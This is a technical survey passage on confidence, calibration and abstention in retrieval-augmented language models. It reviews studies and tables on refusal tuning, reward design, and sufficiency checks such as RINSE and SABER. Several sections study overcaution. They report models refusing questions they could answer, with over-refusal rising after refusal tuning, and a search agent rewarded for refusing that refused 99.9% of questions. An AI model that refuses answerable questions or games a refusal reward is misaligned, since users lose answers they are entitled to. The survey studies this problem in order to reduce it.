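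## Confidence and internal states at the two extremes

Refusal rates don't measure how confident a model is in the answers it still gives. With a measure of that confidence, an operator could withhold doubtful answers, but useless documents distort some of the usual measures. Researchers have also examined models' *hidden states*, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer, to see what changes when a model refuses.

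### Agreement among repeated answers

Many companies don't publish their models' weights, but anyone can ask a model the same question several times. If it answers "all clear" every time, it's probably surer than if it gives a different answer each time. Zhou and colleagues take the most common of their 16 sampled answers, *r̄*, as the final answer and use its share as the confidence:

$$\mathrm{Agree}=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\mathbf{1}(r_i=\bar r)$$

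A second measure, based on entropy, also takes account of how the remaining answers are spread. If *p*<sub>j</sub> is the share of samples that give the *j*-th distinct answer, then

$$\mathrm{Ent}=1-\frac{H}{H_{\max}},\qquad H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

where *H*<sub>max</sub> scales the result to run from 0 to 1. Confidence is 1 when all the answers agree and falls as they spread more evenly over more alternatives.

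The *Brier score* tests whether such numbers can be trusted. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here is an invented example with two questions:

| Samples that agree | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16, on a correct answer | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 12 of 16, on a wrong answer | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 |

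The Brier score is the average of the last column, 0.3125. Lower is better, and giving every answer 50% confidence scores 0.25. A model that gives every answer 100% confidence scores exactly its error rate, so a low Brier score can come from high accuracy as well as from giving wrong answers lower confidence.

### Calibration with and without a supporting document

A model is well *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Zhou and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model on the English questions in RGB, a dataset for testing RAG. The table shows the model's Brier scores under four ways of measuring confidence.

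| Measure of confidence | Closed-book | Ten noise documents | One supporting, nine noise | Five supporting, five noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.126 | 0.305 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| Agreement | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 | 0.023 |
| Similarity of the sampled answers (eigenvalues) | 0.202 | 0.232 | 0.289 | 0.271 |

With confidence measured by entropy, ten noise documents more than doubled the Brier score to 0.305, which is worse than the 0.25 that comes from giving every answer 50%. The score based on simple agreement stayed below 0.25. Replacing one noise document with a supporting document cut the entropy-based score to a tenth, and adding ten more noise documents then made almost no difference (0.033).

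The scores with supporting documents are very low largely because accuracy is high. A model that was certain of every answer and right 97% of the time would also score 0.030.

The pattern also depends on the measure. Noise seemed to improve calibration when the model stated its confidence along with its answer. A supporting document made calibration worse on the similarity measure, which compares the meanings of the sampled answers. Zhou and colleagues rely mainly on the agreement-based measures because these generally performed best, so their conclusion that noise harms calibration is specific to those measures.

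### More refusals and more overconfidence

These scores exclude refusals, because a refusal has no answer whose confidence could be checked. A model can therefore refuse more often and still be overconfident in the answers it gives. Suppose a model given useless passages refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers the other 60 with an average confidence of 80%, but gets only 24 right. Its accuracy on those 60 is 40%, so it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. Refusing would help if a model mainly refused questions it would otherwise get wrong, but when Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B in Chinese, its refusals were almost unrelated to whether it would have answered correctly.

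Qwen's entropy-based Brier score hardly moved, from 0.253 closed-book to 0.256 with ten noise documents, even though the share of its answers that were correct fell from 41.1% to 16.8%. The steady score seems to contradict the English result, but a lower share of correct answers makes a good Brier score easier to get. If those percentages cover the same answers, giving every answer a confidence equal to the overall share correct would have scored 0.242 closed-book and 0.140 with noise. Qwen's confidence was about as good as this baseline without documents and much worse with noise. A separate score that includes refusals rose from 0.245 to 0.325.

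Zhou and colleagues also plotted confidence against accuracy. Without documents, the models were slightly underconfident on the questions they knew best. With noise they became strongly overconfident, and with one supporting document they were underconfident on most kinds of question.

One likely reason is that all 16 samples are generated from the same passages. If a passage gives the singer's name as Anne Archer, most of the samples may repeat it, and taking more samples won't reveal the mistake. To avoid this, *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) proposes varying the queries, the documents and the model's reasoning before comparing answers. Copying can't fully explain Zhou and colleagues' results, though, because noise also made the confidence scores more scattered.

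### Why standard uncertainty measures fail

Even a random document can make a model look more certain. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven uncertainty measures on two older models, using about 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. One measure is roughly a count of the different meanings among ten sampled answers, so a score of 1 means they all agree.

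| Model and dataset | No document | Random document | Gold document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 3.06 | 2.48 | 1.21 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 2.52 | 2.21 | 1.68 |
| Llama 2 7B, PopQA | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 2.83 | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 2.04 | 1.65 | 1.41 |
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, Mistral's answers to the same question agreed with each other as closely after a random document as after one chosen to contain the answer. This may be partly because ten identical refusals would also count as perfect agreement.

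The prompts also differed. Without a document, the prompt contained only an instruction to answer the question. With one, it stated that the model "MUST respond with an answer" of at most ten tokens, from the document or from memory. Shorter answers can vary less, so some of the drop in the first two columns probably comes from the prompt. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between random and gold documents.

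Uncertainty doesn't always fall. Uncertainty measures based on token probabilities sometimes rose on TriviaQA, and *URAG* (2026) reports that adding ten random documents to ten retrieved ones, rather than replacing them, lowered both accuracy and certainty on two of three test sets.

Soudani and colleagues set out five rules for how uncertainty should change when a model gets a document:

- If the answer stays the same and the document supports it, uncertainty should fall.
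- If the answer stays the same and the document contradicts it, uncertainty should rise.
- If the answer changes from wrong to right, uncertainty should fall.
- If the answer changes from right to wrong, uncertainty should rise.
- If the answer stays the same and the document is unrelated, uncertainty should stay about the same.

The measures generally followed the two rules under which they should fall and broke the two under which they should rise. A measure that fell whenever a document was added would produce the same pattern, so following the first two rules is only weak evidence that a measure responds to the document's content. When search results changed Llama 2's answer on PopQA from right to wrong, the count of distinct meanings in its answers still dropped, from 2.59 to 1.45.

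When Llama 2 kept its answer after reading a random document, the count of meanings on PopQA barely changed (2.27 to 2.22), although the average over all questions nearly halved. The drop must therefore have come mostly from questions where the random document changed the answer. Soudani and colleagues then adjusted the measures using a model that checks whether the document supports the answer. On PopQA with ordinary search results, adjusting the count of meanings raised the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one from 62% to 72%, where guessing gives 50%. This supports their diagnosis that the standard measures don't account for the relation between the document and the answer.

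The confidence a model states when asked is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters state a confidence from 0% to 100% after reading three search results. They sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. This measure, the *expected calibration error*, averaged above 0.4 for every model.

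When Liu and colleagues added two useless passages to a gold passage, the two models in that test became more confident, although the added passages gave them no new evidence. The researchers suggest that the extra text itself creates false certainty. They didn't test contexts without a gold passage in that experiment, or compare useless text with other ways of lengthening the prompt.

Models can still express doubt when every passage is clearly irrelevant. *I Don't Know* (2026) reports that GPT and Mistral models replied "I don't know" in 234 of 240 runs with irrelevant contexts. With relevant contexts, adding a step in which the model reflects on its own uncertainty reduced GPT's confident answers from 22 of 30 questions to 12.

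### Hidden states under three kinds of document

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) compares hidden states when the prompt contains a relevant document, a distracting one, a random one or none. The study used Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 17B and Qwen3-Next 80B, with 200 questions from each of four datasets. GPT-5 labeled the search results as relevant or distracting, and the random documents were search results for a different question.

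For each prompt, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer and compressed it to two dimensions to plot it. Random documents moved this state furthest from its position with no document, while relevant documents moved it little. To check the plots, they trained a simple classifier, which could distinguish states with either kind of document from states with no document. On TriviaQA, the average distance from the classifier's dividing line was 0.54–0.78 for random documents and only 0.25–0.43 for relevant ones.

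The models were also more likely to abstain when the state had moved far. The next table shows Gemma's responses to TriviaQA questions that it could answer closed-book. A *base* model is trained only to continue text, while an *instruction-tuned* model is trained further to follow requests.

| Document | Base: correct | Base: abstained | Instruction-tuned: correct | Instruction-tuned: abstained |
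|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4% | 3.4% | 90.4% | 3.1% |
| Distracting | 79.5% | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.8% |
| Random | 89.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 97.6% |

The base model's hidden states hardly changed when it was given random documents, and it kept answering. This is good evidence that the tuned model's refusals don't come from a lack of knowledge. The effect was weaker in Llama 4, whose tuned version still answered 38.7% of such questions correctly with a random document.

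Yeh and Li conclude that models internally recognize useless context and shift into a refusal mode, which instruction tuning amplifies. The comparison with base models supports the claim about instruction tuning well. But the paper doesn't give the prompt used to question the models, so the tuned models may simply have been better at following any instruction in it to use the document.

The link between movement and refusal is also partly a product of the method. The state at the last prompt token determines the first word of the response, and a refusal usually starts differently from an answer, so a large shift may be the refusal itself, measured one step early, rather than its cause. Yeh and Li did not run a causal test, such as copying the state from a run with a random document into a run without one and checking whether the model then refuses.

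Their comparison of layers is more informative because it includes layers further from the output. In Llama 4, the internal states for random documents were separate from the others by layer 23. The states for relevant and distracting documents overlapped heavily until about layer 35 and never fully separated. It seems easy for a model to detect that a document is off topic, but much harder to detect that a document on the right topic lacks the answer. This fits the behaviour of models that abstain on random text but answer from hard negatives.

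Yeh and Li also argue that relevant documents often have too little influence on hard questions (those the model gets wrong closed-book), because the hidden state moves so little. But the size of the movement is a poor guide to influence. With a relevant document, the tuned Gemma correctly answered 65.2% of the hard TriviaQA questions, all of which it had gotten wrong without one.

They suggest that for easy questions a relevant document works as confirmation. If so, the model should give its correct answers a higher probability after reading one. The probability rose significantly in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but tended to fall in 4 of the other 5.

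One relevant document kept the model's internal state stable when Yeh and Li added three useless ones. Gemma's accuracy on the easy TriviaQA questions fell from 90.4% with the relevant document alone to 87.7% with three random documents added and 82.6% with three distracting ones. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, calibration scores similarly recovered once one document supported the answer.

### Estimating the reliability of memory and documents separately

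A single confidence score can't show whether the memory or the document is at fault. SABER, a system that Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, describe, makes a separate estimate for each. It leaves the language model unchanged and works in four steps:

1. It records the model's hidden state after the question alone.
2. The model reasons its way to an answer three times from memory and three times from the document.
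3. The model reads each piece of reasoning with a prompt asking whether it is reliable, and SABER averages the hidden states separately for memory and for the document.
4. Two small neural networks use these numbers to estimate the chance that the answer from memory is right and the chance that the answer from the document is right.

SABER gives the answer with the higher estimate, or abstains if both are below 0.5. For the AC question with only the calculator article, the estimate for the document should be low and the one for memory high, so the system would answer "all clear". An agreement score couldn't show this difference if every answer was generated with the article in the prompt.

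Zhu and colleagues trained the networks on about 55,000 examples per model, labelled by whether each answer was correct. With Llama 3.1 8B, SABER answered 65.0% of the test questions and got 16.2% of those answers wrong. The prompting method with the best overall score answered 59.8% and got 28.8% wrong. Across four models, 13–17% of SABER's answers were wrong. Raising SABER's cut-off to 0.9 lowered its error rate with Llama to 9.1%, so higher estimates go with fewer errors. The comparison with prompting favours SABER because only SABER was trained on labelled examples.

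Most of the useful information came from the hidden states recorded after the model had reasoned. The state recorded after it had read only the question worked noticeably worse, so SABER depends more on how the model's attempted answers turn out than on earlier signs of what it knows. As with Huq and colleagues' classifier, SABER's success doesn't show that the model itself uses this information when deciding whether to answer.

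The datasets in this test consist largely of documents altered to conflict with the truth or with the model's memory, so the results may not carry over to contexts that are merely useless. Zhu and colleagues also tested how well SABER transfers by leaving out one dataset at a time during training, this time without letting SABER abstain. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on TriviaQA fell only from 83.9% to 82.2%, but accuracy on ConflictBank, whose documents follow an unusual template, fell from 79.7% to 54.3%. Some of what the networks learn is evidently specific to the style of the documents, so a developer would need labelled examples that resemble the collection the system will search.

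## Training, thresholds and separate checks: what each gains and costs

SABER leaves the language model unchanged, but developers can also retrain it, withhold answers when its confidence is low, or check the passages with a separate program. All of these can make refusals more common, which usually improves results when every document is noise. Whether they help overall depends on how many good answers they prevent, especially when the documents contain the answer.

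### Refusal tuning and in-context fine-tuning

Refusal tuning, the method of *R-Tuning* (2023), works in three steps:

1. Ask the model a set of training questions without documents, and find the ones it gets wrong.
2. Set "I don't know" as the target response for those questions, and keep the correct answer as the target for the rest.
3. Fine-tune the model on these pairs.

In the original tests, a tuned LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters refused 96.6% of the questions in FalseQA, a set of unanswerable questions. The model refused 8.9% before any fine-tuning and 18.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, although the prompt allowed refusals in both cases. Because FalseQA contains no answerable questions, the test can't measure how often the model wrongly refuses them.

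In-context fine-tuning puts documents into the training prompts as well. Zhou and colleagues made four versions from the same training questions:

- **Noise only.** The passages are all noise. The target is the correct answer if the model knows it from memory, and "I don't know" if it doesn't.
- **Supporting only.** The passages all support the answer, and the target is always the correct answer.
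- **Mixed.** Supporting and noise passages appear together, and the target is always the correct answer.
- **Combined.** The training set contains the noise-only and mixed examples.

The trained models were tested on the 300 questions on which untrained Qwen2.5 7B had refused to answer indiscriminately. The next table shows the outcomes with ten noise passages, calculated from the published rates. "Known" questions are the 152 that the untrained model could answer from memory.

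| Training | Correct | Refused, known | Refused, unknown | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 54 | 55 | 159 |
| Refusal tuning | 25 | 103 | 112 | 60 |
| Noise only | 100 | 41 | 86 | 73 |
| Supporting only | 120 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Mixed | 129 | 0 | 0 | 171 |
| Combined | 123 | 3 | 15 | 159 |

Refusal tuning raised over-refusal from 35.5% to 67.8%. The tuned model refused 75.7% of the unknown questions, so its refusals still depended little on what it knew. Without documents, it answered 33.6% of the known questions wrongly, up from 21.7%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training made the model more willing to refuse but caused it to lose some of its knowledge.

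Noise-only training did much better. Over-refusal fell to 27.0%, the model refused 58.1% of the unknown questions, and it gave three times as many correct answers as before. Training with supporting passages, alone or mixed with noise, eliminated over-refusal but also eliminated proper refusals. Noise-only training produced 29 fewer correct answers than the mixed version and 98 fewer wrong ones.

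The ranking changes when one of the ten passages supports the answer:

| Training | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 259 | 0 | 41 | 86.3% |
| Refusal tuning | 238 | 21 | 41 | 83.0% |
| Noise only | 193 | 69 | 38 | 78.7% |
| Supporting only | 248 | 0 | 52 | 82.7% |
| Mixed | 246 | 0 | 54 | 82.0% |
| Combined | 248 | 0 | 52 | 82.7% |

Every trained version lost overall accuracy, and the noise-only version lost the most. The last column understates its loss, because overall accuracy counts a refusal as correct if the model didn't know the answer from memory, even when a passage in the prompt supplies it. This rule counted 43 of the noise-only model's 69 refusals as correct. The model answered only 64.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 86.3% for the untrained model. Its training examples never contained a useful passage, so it had learned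 to rely on its memory.

Most of this loss disappears when all ten passages support the answer. On Zhou and colleagues' score for how well a model uses supporting passages, refusal tuning and noise-only training then both reached 0.750, close to the untrained model's 0.759, and supporting-only training reached 0.824. The trained models seem to struggle mainly with finding one good passage among several bad ones.

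Thakur and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain. One was a 3-billion-parameter model trained with Trust-Align, which Song and colleagues developed for their documents-only standard. With one search, it correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, up from 35.7% for its base model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. None of the three models clearly improved on the best combinations of abstaining and answering that ordinary models had reached.

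### Why "I don't know" examples can backfire

Adding refusals to the training data doesn't always produce more refusals. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with their contexts, separately for MuSiQue and HotpotQA. In one version, every target was the correct answer. In a second, they changed a random 20% of the targets to "I don't know". In a third, they changed the same number but chose them from contexts that their automatic judge had found insufficient. These are the results on MuSiQue:

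| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 19.6% | 53.6% | 26.8% |
| Llama, answers only | 29.2% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama, 20% random refusals | 26.8% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Llama, 20% refusals on insufficient contexts | 25.0% | 38.8% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, none | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Mistral, answers only | 31.4% | 0.0% | 68.6% |
| Mistral, 20% random refusals | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
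| Mistral, 20% refusals on insufficient contexts | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

Every fine-tuned version abstained less and gave more wrong answers than the model before fine-tuning, on HotpotQA as well. Choosing the refusals by whether the context was sufficient worked hardly better than choosing them at random.

The proportions may explain this. The judge labelled 55.4% of the MuSiQue contexts in Joren and colleagues' test sample insufficient. If the training questions were similar, about 1,100 of the 2,000 contexts were insufficient, but only 400 had "I don't know" as the target. The other 700 or so would have taught the model to answer without enough evidence. Joren and colleagues didn't test a version that changed the target for every insufficient context.

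### Rewarding a correct judgement of the evidence

Reinforcement learning lets a model try many responses and makes those that receive a higher reward more likely. A small, fixed reward for refusing is a simple way to teach abstention, but it can make a model refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of 0.05 led a search agent trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of questions. If a correct answer receives 1 and a wrong one receives 0, refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 5%. Many questions may fall below that threshold early in training, and an agent that learns to refuse them never gets the practice it needs to answer them.

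*GRACE* makes the reward for refusing depend on the documents instead of keeping it fixed. Several search systems fetch passages for each training question. The researchers make sure that half of the resulting contexts contain the gold passages. In the other half, they replace any gold passages with distractors, so the model can't use the number of passages to tell which half a context belongs to.

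The model must then label the evidence sufficient or insufficient. It earns 0.5 points for using the required format and 1 more if the label is right. If it correctly labels the evidence sufficient, it earns further points for quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer. If it labels the evidence insufficient, it may still guess from memory with a warning, but the guess earns no points.

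Suppose the model puts the probability that the context is sufficient at *s*, and expects to earn *c* points for its quotation and answer. Leaving out the format points, declaring the evidence sufficient earns *s*(1 + *c*) on average, and declaring it insufficient earns 1 − *s*. Answering therefore pays when

$$s>\frac{1}{2+c}$$

If *c* is 1, the model should answer whenever it estimates the chance of sufficient evidence to be above one third. The reward favours answering, and because half of the training contexts are sufficient, always answering earns more than always refusing.

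The table shows the share of correct responses before and after training. For insufficient contexts, a response is correct if it signals the lack of evidence. QASPER consists of questions about research papers.

| Model and dataset | Sufficient, before | Sufficient, after | Insufficient, before | Insufficient, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, QASPER | 78.8% | 74.3% | 42.2% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% | 91.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
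| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 70.6% | 70.1% | 30.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% | 88.9% | 89.2% | 44.6% |

Three of the four rows are encouraging, because the models either improved a lot on one kind of context without losing much on the other, or improved slightly on both. In the last row, Llama refused most HotpotQA questions before training and answered most of them after it, including more than half of those with insufficient evidence. The researchers trained and tested each model on the same dataset and ran the training only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

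Rewards that cover only one side gave more lopsided results. After Trust-Align training, Qwen3 4B signalled missing evidence in 96.6% of the insufficient HotpotQA contexts but correctly answered only 11.5% of the questions with sufficient contexts. An 8-billion-parameter model from ARENA, whose reward doesn't allow for missing evidence, correctly answered 87.8% of the questions with sufficient contexts but never signalled missing evidence.

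*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* argues against training the answering model to abstain, because such training teaches the model the limits of its own knowledge instead of how to judge evidence. Developers must also repeat the training for every new model, and later fine-tuning can undo it. The first objection fits refusal tuning well, whose labels come from closed-book answers, but fits *GRACE* poorly, whose reward depends on whether the gold passages are present. The other two objections apply to both.

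### A threshold in two stages

Developers can also use a rule outside the model to decide when it should refuse. The simplest rule is to refuse when the model's uncertainty after reading the documents is above a cut-off. This uncertainty can be measured, for example, by how much the model's repeated answers disagree. When Zhou and colleagues applied this rule to untrained Qwen with ten noise passages, overall accuracy rose from 29.0% to 43.7%, but over-refusal rose from 35.5% to 77.0%. The noise had made the model uncertain about facts it knew, and the rule did not distinguish these cases from those where the model didn't know the answer.

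Their two-stage rule therefore also measures the uncertainty without documents, *U*<sub>LLM</sub>, and compares it with the uncertainty when documents are present, *U*<sub>RALM</sub>:

$$\Delta U=U_{\mathrm{RALM}}-U_{\mathrm{LLM}}$$

In the first stage, a low *U*<sub>LLM</sub> suggests that the model knows the answer, and Δ*U* helps show whether the documents have supplied or disturbed it. The system can then answer from memory or from the documents. It goes on to the second stage only if neither seems to supply an answer, and there it refuses if the uncertainty is above the usual cut-off.

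Suppose Qwen answers "all clear" in 15 of 16 closed-book attempts but gives scattered answers after reading the calculator article. Under the simple rule it would refuse to answer, but under the two-stage rule it would keep the answer from memory, because its answers were consistent before it read the article.

The next table compares the two rules on all-noise contexts.

| Model | Over-refusal, simple | Over-refusal, two-stage | Overall accuracy, simple | Overall accuracy, two-stage |
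|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77.0% | 28.2% | 43.7% | 52.3% |
| Noise-only training | 46.2% | 17.6% | 67.3% | 72.9% |
| Supporting-only training | 24.3% | 10.6% | 68.3% | 69.7% |

The two-stage rule was better for every model. The last row also shows that training and thresholds can complement each other. The supporting-only model never refused by itself, and its overall accuracy with noise was 40.0%. But its confidence predicted its accuracy better than the untrained model's did, so adding a threshold could produce the missing refusals.

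The untrained model's scores are not quite consistent. Its over-refusal rate of 28.2% and reported error rate of 10.4% imply that it correctly answered about 61% of the questions it knew, but its reported F1 for correct answers, 0.240, is far too low for that. The trained models' results are more consistent, so they are better evidence for the rule.

Zhou and colleagues' main comparison covers only all-noise contexts, and they chose the cut-offs by trying many values on a separate set of questions. The rule also requires a second round of sampling without documents. It could still go wrong on a fluent false passage, because Soudani and colleagues found that uncertainty can fall even when documents change a correct answer to a wrong one. Δ*U* would then look as if the passage had helped.

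### Combining a sufficiency label with confidence

Joren and colleagues use a label for the context instead of a second measure of uncertainty. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question and rates its confidence, *c*. Open models generate 20 answers and judge repeatedly whether they are correct. Proprietary models, which cost more to query, give their two most likely answers with a probability for each.
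2. FLAMe, the smaller of their sufficiency judges, labels the context *z* = 1 if it is sufficient and *z* = 0 if it isn't.
3. A logistic regression, fitted on questions with known answers, combines the two numbers into an estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong.
4. The system abstains if that chance is too high.

In symbols, with σ as the function that turns any number into a probability,

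$$P(\text{wrong})=\sigma(b_0+b_1c+b_2z)$$

The label can therefore raise or lower the confidence needed for an answer, but it does not by itself determine whether the system answers. This also limits the damage from an overly strict judge, since the system can still give a very confident answer when the label is "insufficient".

Changing the cut-off changes both *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers, and *selective accuracy*, the share of those answers that are correct. A fair comparison holds coverage fixed, because almost any system can become more accurate by answering only its easiest questions.

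In this comparison, adding the label to confidence raised selective accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. On HotpotQA, Gemma 27B gained more than 10 points when it answered only its safest questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5 points at about 70% coverage. The label didn't help for Gemma on MuSiQue, where overall accuracy was only 18.4% and the regression gave the label a weight of zero.

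The method works with models that developers can't retrain, and an operator can change the cut-off without changing how the model answers. It still needs questions with known answers to fit the regression.

### RINSE and the cost of a gate

A separate check can also run before the model answers, which saves the cost of generating an answer that the system would then withhold. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* proposes such a check, called RINSE, which gives a set of passages three scores:

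- **Content coverage.** RINSE splits the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for the best match to each piece in the passages. A piece without a good match suggests that some of the evidence is missing.
- **Answer span.** A small reading-comprehension model compares the most answer-like phrase in each passage with the option that the passage contains no answer. RINSE keeps the best result.
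- **Joint reading.** A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reads the question and the five most relevant passages together. RINSE measures how far its hidden state lies in a direction that separated sufficient from insufficient contexts in the training data.

If the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born, and the passages mention an award in 2019 but no date of birth, the first score might be low because nothing matches "born". The second might still be high because 2019 looks like an answer.

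For question *q* and passages *E*, let *h*<sub>r</sub> be the raw score from reader *r*. Raw scores tend to grow with the number of passages, so RINSE subtracts the amount expected for a set of that size, *c*<sub>r</sub>(|*E*|). It then puts the three scores on the same scale, using the mean *μ*<sub>r</sub> and standard deviation *σ*<sub>r</sub> from the training data, and adds them:

$$s(q,E)=\sum_{r}\frac{h_r(q,E)-c_r(|E|)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

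Across six datasets, RINSE scored the sufficient member of a pair higher 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The frontier model GPT-6 Luna scored 78.4% with Joren and colleagues' prompt. The three scores compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, NeoQA's invented news stories still contain answer-like phrases after the researchers delete the needed article, and the answer-span score alone did no better than chance there.

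Luna's scores make RINSE's advantage look larger than it is, because Luna gave only yes-or-no labels. It gave both members of a pair the same label in 26% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset, and each tie counted as half a success. With 57% ties, the highest possible score is 71.5%, even if every other pair is ranked correctly. RINSE has a clearer advantage in speed, typically taking 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor.

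Ranking pairs well also doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a working system needs one cut-off for all questions. When the researchers used RINSE to decide whether to call the 12 models they had tested earlier, the average answer rate fell from 63.6% to 51.1% when the evidence was insufficient, and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. RINSE stopped about a fifth of the unwanted answers and about a tenth of the wanted ones.

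### Checking the documents against memory

RINSE checks whether the passages contain enough information, so a fluent false passage can pass. Setiawan tried to catch such passages in GRAB-RAG by comparing them with what the model remembers. Both of the checks begin in the same way:

1. The model answers from the documents under the abstention prompt. If it abstains, the system abstains.
2. The model answers again without documents. If it abstains or gives a confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the answer from the documents.
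3. If the model is confident in its closed-book answer, the system runs one of two comparisons.

The *conflict check* abstains unless the two answers have nearly the same wording. The *entailment check* abstains if a separate model finds a passage that contradicts the closed-book answer.

| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with all gold passages | Correct answers withheld with all gold passages |
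|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention prompt only | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% (by definition) |
| With conflict check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| With entailment check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

Both checks cut answers to misleading contexts by about two thirds, but the conflict check is hardly better than refusing at random. With the conflict check, only 33.4% of the questions with gold passages still get an answer. Withholding answers at random until the same share remained would also have reduced answers to misleading contexts to about 17.5%. The entailment check does better than random refusal, reducing answers to misleading contexts to 14.0%, compared with about 28.7% for random refusal matched in the same way.

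The checks withhold so many correct answers because they compare the documents with the models' memory, which rarely held the right answer. If a model wrongly remembers that the architect of the Sydney Opera House came from Sweden, a correct passage about Denmark looks like a conflict, and the system withholds the right answer. Yet the main purpose of retrieval is to supply facts that the model lacks or misremembers. On HotpotQA, by contrast, Phi-4-mini abstained on 95% of the closed-book questions, so the checks had almost no remembered answers to compare with the documents, and its answer rate for misleading contexts barely changed.

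The entailment check also fails when the model's memory contains the same error as the passage. On Natural Questions with misleading contexts, every Llama answer that passed this check was wrong. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools and doesn't recommend them for real systems. SABER partly addresses the problem of shared errors by estimating whether the model's memory is reliable before trusting it.

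### When to refuse every insufficient context

The simplest way to use a sufficiency judge is to have the model abstain whenever the judge labels the context insufficient. Joren and colleagues call this heavy-handed, because the leading models they tested still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. A model may already know the answer, or it may combine a fact from a passage with one from memory. Other correct answers are lucky guesses or come from contexts that the judge wrongly labeled insufficient.

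Gemini 1.5 Pro's results on FreshQA show the cost. With insufficient contexts, it gave 42 correct answers and 41 wrong ones, so a blanket rule would lose one correct answer for each error it prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention. If a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*λ*, then answering is worthwhile only when the share of answers that are correct, *a*, satisfies

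$$a>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, answering is worthwhile only if *a* is above 50%, and Gemini is just above that. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm, *a* must be above 83%, and refusing all these questions is clearly better. Joren and colleagues likewise suggest strict settings for medicine and permissive ones for creative work. Blanket refusal also suits an operator who requires a source for every answer, since the documents don't fully support the discarded answers.

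In a medical test by Won and colleagues, a system with a separate check gave far fewer wrong answers and slightly fewer correct ones than a single trained model. Their system, Sieve and Sage, uses a small classifier to reject sets of documents that contain misleading evidence, then passes the remaining sets to a language model trained to abstain when evidence is missing. On 491 questions from MedQA, it gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 from a model trained by Divide-Then-Align, the method of Sun and colleagues. It covered 86.2% of the answerable questions, compared with 91.4% for the Divide-Then-Align model, and the published rates imply that it gave 46 correct answers, compared with 54.

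That is an excellent trade-off for a medical system, but the test favoured caution because only 116 of the 491 contexts should have led to an answer, and the researchers had written many of the misleading documents themselves. In a system whose searches usually succeed, the same caution would prevent fewer errors and withhold more correct answers.

How much a system loses by abstaining also depends on what it does next. When the classifier rejected a set of five documents, Won and colleagues removed each document in turn and checked the remaining four again. On 113 rejected sets from a version of Natural Questions, this raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7%. Passing the questions to a more capable model instead raised it to 71.6%. If evidence is missing, the system has to search again, and searching again made the models tested by Thakur and colleagues less likely to abstain when they lacked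 the answer.
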